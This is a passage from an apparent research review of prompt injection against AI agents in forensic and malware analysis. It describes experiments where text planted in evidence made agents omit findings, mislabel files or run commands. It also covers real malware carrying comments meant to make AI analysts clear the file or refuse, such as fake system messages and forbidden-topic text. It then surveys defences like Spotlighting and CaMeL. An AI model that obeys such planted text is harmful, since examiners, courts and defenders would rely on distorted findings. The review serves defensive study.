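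### Comparing the two set-ups

| | Autopsy experiments | Velociraptor study |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Copies of synthetic disks | A live Windows computer |
| Who plants the text | The owner, before the seizure | An intruder, who may still be active |
| Main model | gemma-4-12b | qwen3-235B |
| What the agent can do by default | Read the open case | Depends on its role, and an administrator can run commands on many machines |
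| Results | One recorded run of each attack | Demonstrations, and 800 trials of one outcome |

In the Autopsy experiments, the agent often failed to find the planted text, whereas Nakajima's requests directed his agent to it. Both requests that he prints in full, A and D, name the computer and tell the agent to collect its scheduled tasks, so the results were bound to include the planted text. His rates therefore measure how often a model suppressed the finding after receiving the text, and they would be lower for an agent that had to decide where to look. This matters less in incident response than it would for a seized laptop, because a competent investigator of a break-in will check the scheduled tasks anyway.

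The two studies' results on model size are also hard to reconcile. Breitinger and colleagues found that larger models resisted more often, but qwen3-235B, with almost 20 times as many parameters as gemma-4-12b, suppressed the finding in 98 to 100 percent of trials under three of the four requests. The studies used different planted texts and model families, so they cannot isolate the effect of size, but they give laboratories good reason not to assume that a larger model will be safe. All four of Nakajima's models date from 2025, and nobody has published the same trials on the strongest models of late 2026.

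An agent's mistake can also be harder to undo in Velociraptor than in Autopsy. The agent in Autopsy worked on a copy, so an examiner who discovered the false warning could delete it and start again from the preserved image. A command that an agent runs through Velociraptor changes a live computer, possibly including the traces the analyst needs, and there may be no earlier copy to return to.

The studies agree that removing the agent's ability to write files, run commands or reach a network prevents the attacks that depend on those abilities, but does not stop the photographs from being labelled as triceratopses or the agent from leaving the malicious task out of its report.

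Neither study tested a commercial forensic agent such as Cellebrite's Genesis. The commercial products that Sanna and colleagues tested were only classifiers. Neither study had examiners or analysts review the agent's answers in realistic conditions, so it is unknown how many of the errors a person would have caught.

### What a proof of concept establishes

A proof of concept shows that an attack can work from beginning to end under stated conditions. The counterexamples in these studies are enough to refute the previously reasonable claims that a read-only connection to the case protects an agent's findings and that text in a scheduled task reaches the model only as data. The experiments also provide convincing evidence that the planted text caused the agents' behavior. An agent does not save a specific false warning or contact a specific unknown address by chance, and in the first experiment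 the model cited the planted note.

A single success provides almost no information about how often an attack works. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 100 percent. The recorded runs were not the first attempts. Breitinger and colleagues had developed the planted texts in automated tests, so they already had reason to expect the recorded attacks to work. They say that the runs provide no measurement.

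Nakajima's study reports rates, but each applies to one model, one style of request and one scenario. To estimate how often planted text distorts real cases, researchers would also need to know how many devices contain such text, how often agents read it, and how often a person notices the error. Because both studies were demonstrations, they used only devices that contained planted text, so they do not measure how common it is.

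That choice can have a large effect. Suppose one seized device in 1,000 contained planted instructions, the agent opened the relevant file half the time, and it then complied half the time. Planted text would affect one case in 4,000, even though a demonstration of the same attack might succeed on the first try. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured any of the three in casework. The real figures could be higher or lower, and they would vary greatly between an ordinary phone and the network of a company under attack by a skilled group.

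### How developers have responded

Breitinger and colleagues released their paper in October 2026, while they were disclosing the findings to the developers of the affected tools and trying to work with them on countermeasures. They report no reply from the developers and no fix.

Autopsy's manual warns users to find out where their MCP client sends case data, but it doesn't warn them about instructions planted in evidence. It describes Claude Desktop's request for permission before each tool call as a security feature and says Autopsy's developers don't seem able to do anything about it. The developers apparently expected users to find these requests annoying. In the second and third experiments, the same kind of request was the examiner's last chance to stop the agent.

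Nakajima's slides do not mention any contact with Velociraptor's developers. As of November 2026, none of the titles in Velociraptor's list of advisories mentioned MCP or prompt injection. The list does include a conventional flaw with a similar result. *CVE-2026-8795 YAML Injection Leading to Potential Analyst Targeting* describes how, in versions before 0.76.6, a manipulated value in collected evidence could run code with full permissions when an analyst loaded a configuration file generated from it. The developers could fix this flaw because a specific part of their program mishandled the value.

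The absence of a similar advisory for Nakajima's attack does not show that the developers ignored it, because no single developer is clearly responsible for fixing it. Independent programmers wrote several of the bridges that connect Velociraptor to language models, and other companies make the models. According to the abstract of Nakajima's Black Hat Asia talk, the risk is not specific to any one tool and arises whenever someone connects forensic software to an autonomous agent.

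Breitinger and colleagues also proposed changes to SOLVE-IT, a knowledge base of forensic techniques and their known weaknesses. It already had an entry on using AI prompts to question case data, with 34 documented weaknesses, but none concerned evidence that someone had altered to manipulate the agent. The researchers identified four such weaknesses to add. Planted text can make an agent omit a relevant result or return a fabricated one. It can also cause relevant data to be lost, either by making the agent change files on the examiner's computer or by revealing online that an examination is under way.

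## Field observations: malware written to mislead AI analysts

In the experiments on Autopsy and Velociraptor, researchers planted the text themselves. Attackers have been putting similar text in real malware since at least January 2025, because security companies increasingly use language models to help work out what an unknown program does.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an overview for Cisco's Talos group, describes how text planted in malware reaches an AI model. Software extracts the readable text from a suspicious file (a sample) and passes it to the model, which classifies the sample or answers an analyst's questions about it. The planted text targets this model and has no effect on how the malware runs. Older tricks, such as encrypting a program or checking for a debugger, obstruct the tools that take the program apart.

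Security companies have described five cases in some detail.

| Malware | Date | Where the text was | Intended effect | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | January 2025 | Comment in a script | False clearance | Apparently written for penetration testers, then copied by others |
| Skynet | June 2025 | Inside a compiled program | False clearance | Unknown |
| Hades | June 2026 | Comment in a JavaScript file | Refusal and false clearance | Uncertain, but related to earlier campaigns |
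| macOS.Gaslight | June 2026 | Inside a compiled program | Aborted, shortened or refused analysis | North Korea-aligned, with high confidence |
| GuardBreaker | Summer 2026 | Comment in a script | Refusal | UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group |

### Early attempts at false clearance

FRUITSHELL is a simple script that opens a reverse shell, in which the attacked computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. A comment in the script, addressed to AI systems, falsely describes it as harmless. Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type and notes that nothing in the script does what the comment describes. A model can therefore detect that the comment is false by comparing it with the code, and Thornton's experiment with deceptive comments suggests that many models would.

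FRUITSHELL's author may not have been a criminal. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes the script as a tool for penetration testers, who attack a company's systems with its permission. But Google's threat intelligence group has reported it as active in the wild, according to Fetterman. Google's finding means people used the script, but it doesn't show that the comment ever fooled a scanner.

Other people then copied the comment. In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, Talos found the comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. Some were simple, while others belonged to a more advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes almost no effort and the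 people who copied it may never have tested it. The copying also makes the scripts easier to find, since one text search will match all ten.

FRUITSHELL is older, but SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) credits the security company Check Point with the first public account of malware that targets an AI analyst in this way. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The malware's author had named it Skynet.

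Skynet looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. But it checked in several ways whether it was running in a virtual machine, which analysts often use as a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing suspicious programs). It also installed software for Tor, an anonymising network. The planted text was meant to make a model report that the program contained no malware.

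Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after making sure the models had no access they could misuse. Both ignored the planted text and continued the analysis. The researchers appear to have tested each model once, and one failure per model is compatible with almost any success rate. They still thought the attempt was probably far from working.

Check Point's researchers did not attribute Skynet to anyone and could only speculate that the motive was practical interest, technical curiosity or a personal statement. Hendrik de Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack that the program was definitely not as sophisticated as a state's malware.

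The researchers were more concerned about how analysts had begun to use models. Some analysts had connected models through MCP to malware reverse-engineering tools, and a few of these set-ups also let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. In those set-ups, planted text could do more than produce a wrong verdict, as Nakajima later demonstrated with Velociraptor.

### Making the model refuse

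By 2026, malware authors were also trying to make the model stop its analysis. Developers train models to decline requests for help with dangerous things such as weapons, and some providers add filters that block such conversations. A malware author can exploit this by putting text on a forbidden subject in a file, hoping the model will refuse to analyse the rest. This can work without the model believing a false claim or following an instruction, because it relies on the model applying a safety rule where the rule serves no purpose.

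A refusal gives the attacker no verdict instead of a favourable one, and how much this helps the attacker depends on the software around the model. If the software takes a missing answer to mean that nothing is wrong, it in effect clears the file. The attacker gains only time if the software marks the result inconclusive and passes the file to a person.

In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter for Talos, Bianco (2026) warns that refusals can slow or halt an investigation run by AI agents, and that waiting for a person to step in may give the attacker time to finish. He wants security teams to set their own limits on what their models will discuss and to be able to lift some of them temporarily, which providers of the leading models do not allow. This would reduce refusals, but a model with fewer restrictions could still be misled by a false claim or follow a planted instruction.

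Refusals also happen when nobody has planted anything. Talos evaluated 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found that more reasoning sometimes led to blocked responses. Forensic laboratories could often face this problem. In a terrorism case, a suspect's laptop may contain genuine bomb-making instructions, and a model may refuse to read them for the same reason it refuses planted text. The examiner can't tell from the refusal alone whether the text was planted.

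ESET, a Slovak security company, and SentinelLABS both call such attacks prompt injection. In the classification by Breitinger and colleagues, a refusal caused only by the subject of the text fits better under obstruction, because the model fails to process the evidence but does nothing on the attacker's behalf. The distinction matters in practice because training a model to ignore instructions in evidence would not necessarily stop it from refusing to read text about a forbidden subject.

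### Hades

The Hades campaign targeted Python programmers. In June 2026, attackers published malicious releases on the Python Package Index, a public registry of ready-made packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 packages, based on an analysis by the security firm Socket. Each release tried to run automatically when Python started, download software for running JavaScript, and launch a hidden program. That program searched programmers' computers and automated build systems for passwords, access keys and other credentials, according to SC Media. Pillar Security's analysis says another firm, StepSecurity, discovered and named the campaign.

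The hidden program began with a long comment containing false instructions and material likely to trigger a refusal. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's conclusion that the comment was apparently designed to derail scanners and AI assistants that pass the beginning of a file to a model. According to ESET, StepSecurity found text in the same campaign that was instead meant to make the model ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

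The attribution of Hades is loose. Socket noted that Hades followed the same pattern as Mini Shai-Hulud, malware by a group called TeamPCP. Pillar Security traces Hades to Miasma, a strain that had reached 73 of Microsoft's code repositories. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* presents Miasma and Hades as later stages of the Shai-Hulud campaign. But shared code doesn't prove that the same people were responsible. SentinelLABS mentions that Shai-Hulud code had leaked, so anyone who had it could have built on it, just as an impostor could have copied the published Lazarus file names in the Olympic Destroyer case.

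The leaked code also contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, from analysing it. Hades's developers may therefore have taken the idea of obstructing AI analysis from the earlier malware.

The malicious releases got into the registry, but they could have done so without any model reading them, so their presence there doesn't show that the comment deceived a scanner. Socket described what the comment appeared designed to do. ESET and SentinelLABS don't mention any product that the comment fooled in their later summaries of the campaign.

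ESET describes a related attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker filled a package's main file with so much repeated text that a model might run out of context window before it reached the malicious script. The aim was to prevent a full analysis rather than to provoke a refusal. A very large forensic case can also exhaust a model's context window, even when nobody has tampered with the evidence.

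### Two cases linked to states

Someone uploaded macOS.Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research group, noticed it after Apple added it to macOS's built-in malware blocklist in early June. The program lets a remote operator control a Mac and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords.

The malware contains 38 fabricated system messages, many about failures in the system running the analysis. SentinelLABS believes the aim was to make a model treat its session as unreliable and then abort, cut short or refuse the analysis. The earlier examples SentinelLABS cites, including Skynet and Hades, each relied on a single block of planted text.

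A false report of a failure is a planted claim rather than a planted instruction, but it concerns the examiner's system instead of the case. It is easier to check than most claims in evidence because the software that runs the model keeps its own record of failures and doesn't need to rely on the model's output.

SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Its main evidence is that Apple detects the program with a rule from a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean attacks. A related sample also matches a second rule that SentinelLABS links to North Korea. Because SentinelLABS itself made both of these links, outsiders have less to check than they did when Kaspersky exposed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer.

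The researchers examined the file without running it. They do not report testing the 38 messages on a model or finding a product that the messages fooled. At the time of their report, none of VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect a file without running it, detected the program. This cannot be credited to the planted text, because conventional engines look for known code and patterns and do not follow written messages. Apple's rule identified the program by its hash, so even a slightly altered copy would not match.

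Besides the fabricated messages, which target only a model, the program uses a traditional anti-forensic technique that hides evidence from people and conventional tools. Its operator controls it through the messaging service Telegram, using a secret token. An investigator who recovered the token could read the operator's commands, so the program replaces it with a placeholder in its own logs and error messages.

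Later that summer, ESET found a technique it calls GuardBreaker in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers had added a comment on a subject that models refuse to discuss, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, because the script installed MATCHBOIL, a program for delivering further malware that ESET says only this group uses. ESET doesn't state how confident it is in the attribution.

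ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This is plausible, since in other recent attacks the group checked whether a computer was running IDA or Wireshark, two programs that analysts use. But the group could also have added the comment just in case, without knowing what defences the target had. ESET doesn't name any scanner that GuardBreaker fooled.

The comment in GuardBreaker is visible to anyone who opens the script. A human analyst would find it strange and probably become more suspicious, so the trick is useful only if no person looks at the file until it is too late. In contrast, a person who opened the PDF would not see its invisible text.

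### How often the text works

Talos's collection of such malware is the largest described here. Fetterman's overview covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, which Talos groups into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Only FRUITSHELL also appears by name among the five cases above, but companies often name the same malware differently, so the two lists may overlap further.

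The families vary in sophistication. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter published on the same day, singles out MANTLEMAZE. MANTLEMAZE contains text for AI systems and also exploits flawed drivers (the software that lets an operating system control hardware) to switch off a computer's security monitoring. Such malware would still be dangerous even if the model detected the deception.

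Talos also tested the techniques, and the best of them steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's fuller report shows that it applies to the best ones. Picking out the best results after a test also tends to exaggerate them, because some techniques do well partly by luck, especially when there are few runs.

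The 35 percent figure suggests that text of the kind found in real malware can work, which was in doubt after Skynet failed. It is not a success rate for attacks on any particular product. In earlier experiments, rates depended heavily on the model and on how the analyst worded the request.

Fetterman describes planted text as easy to add but inconsistent in its effects. An attacker who sends the same malware to many companies may be satisfied if it gets past one scanner in three. The damage to a company that receives it depends on whether the model makes the final decision. If the model is one of several checks, its wrong verdict may change nothing.

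The text can also backfire, as false assurances sometimes did in Cloudflare's tests. A line written for AI analysts also gives defenders something to search for.

Fetterman is right in principle that planted text is always detectable, because it must be in plain text for a model to read it. But a filter still has to recognise it, and the Microsoft and Google filters that Shah tested missed almost every attack, although all were in plain text.

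Such text is easier to search for in malware than on a phone. Cadieux recommends treating commands addressed to an analysis system as suspicious when they appear inside a program, where they rarely have a legitimate purpose. But a phone whose owner uses a chatbot may contain thousands of harmless instructions to an AI. A search for planted instructions would return these too, and an examiner would have to work out which results, if any, were meant for the laboratory's model.

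### How much of it reaches real computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) has a very different emphasis. This second survey, from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples connected with AI in some way. Only 12 of them, or 3 percent, appeared on customers' computers protected by the company's software, and roughly 15 to 20 appeared in its network data. Unit 42 concludes that most AI-related malware consists of proofs of concept, samples for testing security products, and researchers' own submissions.

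The 405 samples include far more than attempts to mislead AI analysts. Unit 42 counted any malware that used AI, was delivered with its help or merely used its name, including programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in their file names. The 12 samples found on customers' computers belonged to five families, and Unit 42 describes none of them as trying to mislead an AI analyst. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe its authors wrote partly with a language model.

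Unit 42 published its report in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers covers only December 2024 to June 2025. Hades, macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker all came to light about a year later, so the count cannot show whether similar malware is now common on company networks.

Unit 42 counted each distinct file once, so 3 percent of samples does not mean 3 percent of infections. One widely distributed file can do more harm than hundreds that never leave a researcher's computer. A fake recipe application, one of the 12, appeared in more than 50 organisations and caused over 9,600 alerts.

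Unit 42 reports that its products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, and that none required a new method of detection. This is a vendor's assessment of its own products, and it mainly concerns malware written or advertised with the help of AI. But existing detection methods probably also work on malware with planted text. A comment can influence a model that reads the file, but it doesn't change what the program does when it runs, so software that monitors for harmful behaviour can still catch it.

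The surveys are therefore consistent. Talos describes the range of people who have tried to mislead AI analysts, and Unit 42 shows that a large number of samples in public collections is weak evidence that many attacks take place. Skynet, for example, attracted attention as a new idea although the program was unfinished.

### What the collections leave out

Planted text in a sample shows what its author hoped to achieve. To show that it succeeded, researchers would need a record from a working system, such as the log of a scanner that cleared a malicious file after reading the text but detected the same file without it. Talos tested its techniques itself, so its results cover the models it tested but not the scanners that the attackers encountered.

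Samples that successfully misled a model are also the most likely to be missing from these reports. If a company relied entirely on a model and the model cleared a malicious file, people might never examine that file again. The reports cover samples that some other method caught, that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, or that researchers searched for. There may still be few hidden successes, because malware usually faces several kinds of defence and its later behaviour can expose it. But the lack of a documented success is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem.

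How researchers search affects what they find. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit that Talos used. The toolkit searches information about files, such as their extracted text, sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels, without downloading the files. It has up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

That filter would not select a program just because it had a forged Rich header like the one in Olympic Destroyer, though the header might mislead a model just as it might mislead a human analyst. A search for text addressed to AI finds planted instructions and the more obvious planted claims, but not ordinary false evidence that happens to mislead a model. The 84 samples therefore provide almost no information about the plausible false claims that caused Canale's models the most trouble.

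The reports also come from companies that sell security products and benefit from drawing attention to new threats. Their descriptions of individual files are easier to trust than their general conclusions, because the companies usually publish the files' hashes, which other researchers can use to obtain the same files and check the descriptions.

### Malware authors and suspects

These companies got their samples from VirusTotal, package registries and attacks on computer networks, not from devices that police had seized from suspects. The people who wrote the samples were in a different position from someone who expects a search warrant.

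Malware authors can be fairly sure that software will scan their files automatically, and increasingly sure that a language model will read them. They can send a file to many targets, notice which attacks fail and change the next version. A suspect who plants evidence usually has only one device and one chance, doesn't know whether the laboratory uses a model, and may never learn what the model concluded. But Breitinger and colleagues warn that a suspect who guesses which product the police use may be able to practise on a copy of it.

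Intruders and suspects also have different goals. An intruder may need to delay analysis by only a few hours, which a refusal can do. Examining a seized phone can take weeks or months, and the evidence stays in the laboratory, so a suspect gains little from a refusal that an examiner notices. Someone who wants to affect a trial needs an error that nobody discovers, so an omission from a summary is a greater concern than a refusal.

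Being caught also has worse consequences for a suspect than for a malware author, who usually remains anonymous and whose planted comment, if discovered, exposes little beyond the file it is in. When a suspect plants text on their own phone, the investigators who find it already know whose phone it is. They could use the text as evidence that the suspect tried to interfere with the investigation, although the examiner would still have to establish who put it there.

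The two situations overlap when investigators examine a break-in. If macOS.Gaslight infected an employee's Mac, the program would be part of the evidence, and a forensic agent that extracted its text would receive the 38 messages. The field observations therefore apply most directly to incident response, where the malware's author is the person under investigation.

Such text can also reach a seized device without its owner intending it. A programmer under investigation for fraud might have installed one of the Hades packages by accident. An agent that opened the infected file could refuse to continue or report that the package was clean, even though the person who wrote the text had never heard of the case. It would be a serious mistake for an examiner to assume that the owner had planted the text because, as in the Bhima Koregaon case, a file's presence on a computer doesn't establish who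 put it there.

To document that a suspect deliberately planted a sentence on a phone to mislead a model, an investigator would have to preserve the sentence, show that a model had read it, and establish who wrote it and when. To show that it affected the case, they would also need a record of the model's answer and a comparison with its answer when the sentence was absent. A court judgment or police report might mention the sentence without any of this evidence, particularly if the examiner found it by hand and the laboratory didn't use a model.

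Some cases may also go unrecorded because nobody notices them. The newer models in the grading experiment by Wanjura and colleagues rarely mentioned the planted requests. If a forensic agent behaved the same way, it could ignore a suspect's text, give the right answer and leave the examiner unaware that anyone had tried to mislead it.

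## Defensive designs: marking, sandboxing and privilege separation

A defence against planted text can protect the computers the agent can reach, including the examiner's workstation. It can also protect the course of the analysis (which tools the agent calls, on which items and in what order) or the conclusion in the report. Breitinger and colleagues warn that restricting permissions and cutting off the network protect the workstation but not the conclusion. A laboratory choosing a defence therefore has to check which of these it covers.

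Designers can change the text the model receives, limit what the model that reads it can do, or restrict the computer where the agent runs.

### Marking evidence as untrusted

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text comes from the evidence. Hines and colleagues proposed a method for this, called Spotlighting, in 2024. The software that assembles the model's input marks or encodes all outside text and tells the model to treat it only as data. According to Breitinger and colleagues, this cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent on the models of the time. Hines and colleagues noted that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. This is a risk for a commercial forensic product because every customer receives the same scheme. Generating a new random marker for each case would make imitation much harder.

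A laboratory can put the warning in the system prompt or have the host application wrap every tool result in a marked envelope. Breitinger and colleagues consider the envelope stronger. It also covers results from any extra server the examiner attaches, which a tool vendor can't mark from inside its own product. Neither method has a dependable success rate. A warning cut attack success to 0.6 percent in Kim and colleagues' triage experiment but did far less for the log-reading model that Pandey and Bhujang tested. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that methods of this kind generally rely on behaviour the model has learned, so they give no hard guarantee.

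### Detectors

A detector examines text before the agent acts on it and flags any that seems to contain an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, gives the text to a model that injected instructions easily divert from its task. It misses false claims because they don't divert that model.

Detectors can also reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark researchers use most often in this area, has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email and banking, and 629 test cases in which someone has planted an instruction in the data. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 61 percent of AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 66 percent with Spotlighting and 32 percent with a detector. Some tasks were impossible with or without the detector because the planted text had replaced information the model needed.

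A detector that withholds flagged text also withholds whatever else the text contained. That may be acceptable for an email assistant, but in forensics the flagged file is evidence, and probably interesting. A detector should therefore send it to the examiner with a warning instead of removing it. This gives the examiner more leads, and the only drawback is the time spent on false alarms.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

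Developers also train models to weight instructions by their source. The vendor's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, while text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. To teach this, developers plant instructions in tool results during training and reward the model for continuing with the user's task.

The main difficulty in training models to resist injection is producing enough varied attacks. OpenAI built a system that generates them automatically, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company mixed these attacks into the training of GPT-5.6. The company had used attacks from earlier versions of the system since GPT-5.2. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, compared some open Llama models with versions trained to resist injection. Of the defences it added, only this training measurably improved security.

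Such training suits forensics well, because an agent should never follow instructions found in the evidence. To the extent that it works, it protects the machine and the course of the analysis. It also protects the conclusion from those instructions, but not from false claims in the evidence.

### How resistant the models of 2026 are

Published success rates for prompt injection against recent models are low, though they vary with the test. The largest set of figures comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3 percent), and no model resisted every attack. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

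Anthropic publishes figures for its own models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* includes those for Opus 5, along with results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested two other models on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

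| Model | What the test measured | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts by competition participants | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts by competition participants | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
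| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | MultiAgentDojo, 949 cases | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | MultiAgentDojo, 949 cases | 0% |

The large difference between the two rows for Opus 4.6 comes from the setting, since the model is the same. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the figure for 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. A suspect who has never tried the laboratory's software is closer to the single-attempt figure, while one who has practised on a copy is closer to the figure for many attempts.

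Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark rather than immunity, since adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model. Resistance is still improving, however, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of Anthropic's documentation for two more recent models, notes a further gain for Fable 5.1.

These tests measure how often an agent obeyed a planted instruction while browsing, coding or doing office tasks, not how often it believed a forged record. They also provide little evidence about the small local models that a laboratory without an internet connection has to use.

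### Separating the reader from the actor

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, advised assuming that the model can be confused. Privilege separation applies that advice by splitting the system so that the part exposed to untrusted data cannot take consequential actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

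The programmer Simon Willison proposed the best-known version of privilege separation, which uses two models, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees outside text. When outside text needs to be read, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, such as "summary 1". The privileged model handles only the label, but it can ask the software to display summary 1 or pass it to a tool.

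When the privileged model needs the answer to continue, the software can give it the answer in a narrow format, such as a yes or no, a number, or a category from a fixed list. The protection depends on how tightly the designer restricts each field, since an instruction can fit in a free-text field but not in a yes or no.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement that suits triage. Their example is an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices. The software gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. The software then collects the answers. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it but can't affect how the system treats any other file.

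File-by-file reading would have helped in the Autopsy experiment with the rhinoceros photographs, where a note in one file changed what the agent reported about two others. If a separate copy of the model had examined each photograph without seeing the note, the note could not have changed how the photographs were labelled. The model would also have needed access to the images, which it lacked in that experiment. File-by-file reading limits how far some planted claims can spread, as well as planted instructions, which few other defences do.

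A model that reads one message at a time lacks context, so it may not recognise slang or a private arrangement that the rest of the conversation makes obvious. A designer could have the model read whole conversations instead, but then a false statement in one message can influence how the model interprets the others.

### CaMeL: fixing the program first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) identifies a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

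Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a program and a set of rules. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before anything has opened the untrusted data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. Where a line requires reading, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
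3. The interpreter attaches tags to each variable, recording where the value came from and who may see it. If it derives one value from another, the tags carry over, so an address found in an untrusted email is itself untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security rules. It may allow an email to a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

The interpreter is ordinary software, so no wording in the data can make it skip a check. The design also helps privacy, because the privileged model receives only the request. A developer can therefore use a powerful model in the cloud for planning and a weaker one on the user's own computer for reading. A forensic laboratory could get good planning this way without sending case data to an outside company, although it would still have to send the examiner's question, which might itself be confidential.

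### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine a plan, and the agent can only follow paths in that plan. Untrusted data can influence which existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. Computer scientists call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The rules on tags separately protect against sending data where it should not go.

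The exception for branches is important in an investigation. For example, a program might search a suspect's cloud backups only if the chats mention them. Misleading chats could then make it skip the backups, and the guarantee would still hold. The designer can avoid this by having the program search the backups whatever the chats contain. In general, a forensic plan is safer if nothing in the evidence can prevent a search.

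In tests, CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks that depend on the agent taking an action. Its developers wrote that it effectively solves AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the whole benchmark. On MultiAgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time across five models without CaMeL, and 0.2 percent when each agent used it.

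Estimates of the loss in usefulness vary much more. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while the rival system completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark and found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

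Part of CaMeL's drawback is that its planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before the system was reasonably useful. Forensic tools are better suited to this than most because their developers already document the fields they extract, but the contents of a suspect's files are less predictable.

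The design also uses more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a graphical interface and found that it added 1.88 tokens for every token the undefended agent used. A related system that consulted its planner at every step added 29.6.

A defence that borrows only part of CaMeL does not provide CaMeL's full guarantee. *INFUSE* tested a simplified version that checked shell commands against rules derived from the user's request, and the attack success rate stayed roughly unchanged. The benchmark's developers say this result applies only to their own adaptation. Buyers of a forensic product advertised as having a CaMeL-style defence should still ask what the software enforces.

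### A bribery case, step by step

Suppose police seize the laptop of a purchasing manager suspected of taking bribes from a supplier. The examiner asks an agent built like CaMeL to list every invoice from that supplier in 2025, with the amount and the approver's name, and to save the list in the case folder.

The privileged model reads the question and the tool descriptions, then writes the program. The program searches the disk image for documents containing the supplier's name. It passes each one to the quarantined model, which has to fill in four fields: whether the document is an invoice, its date, the amount and the approver. Ordinary code then keeps the invoices from 2025, sorts them by date and saves a table that includes the location of each source file.

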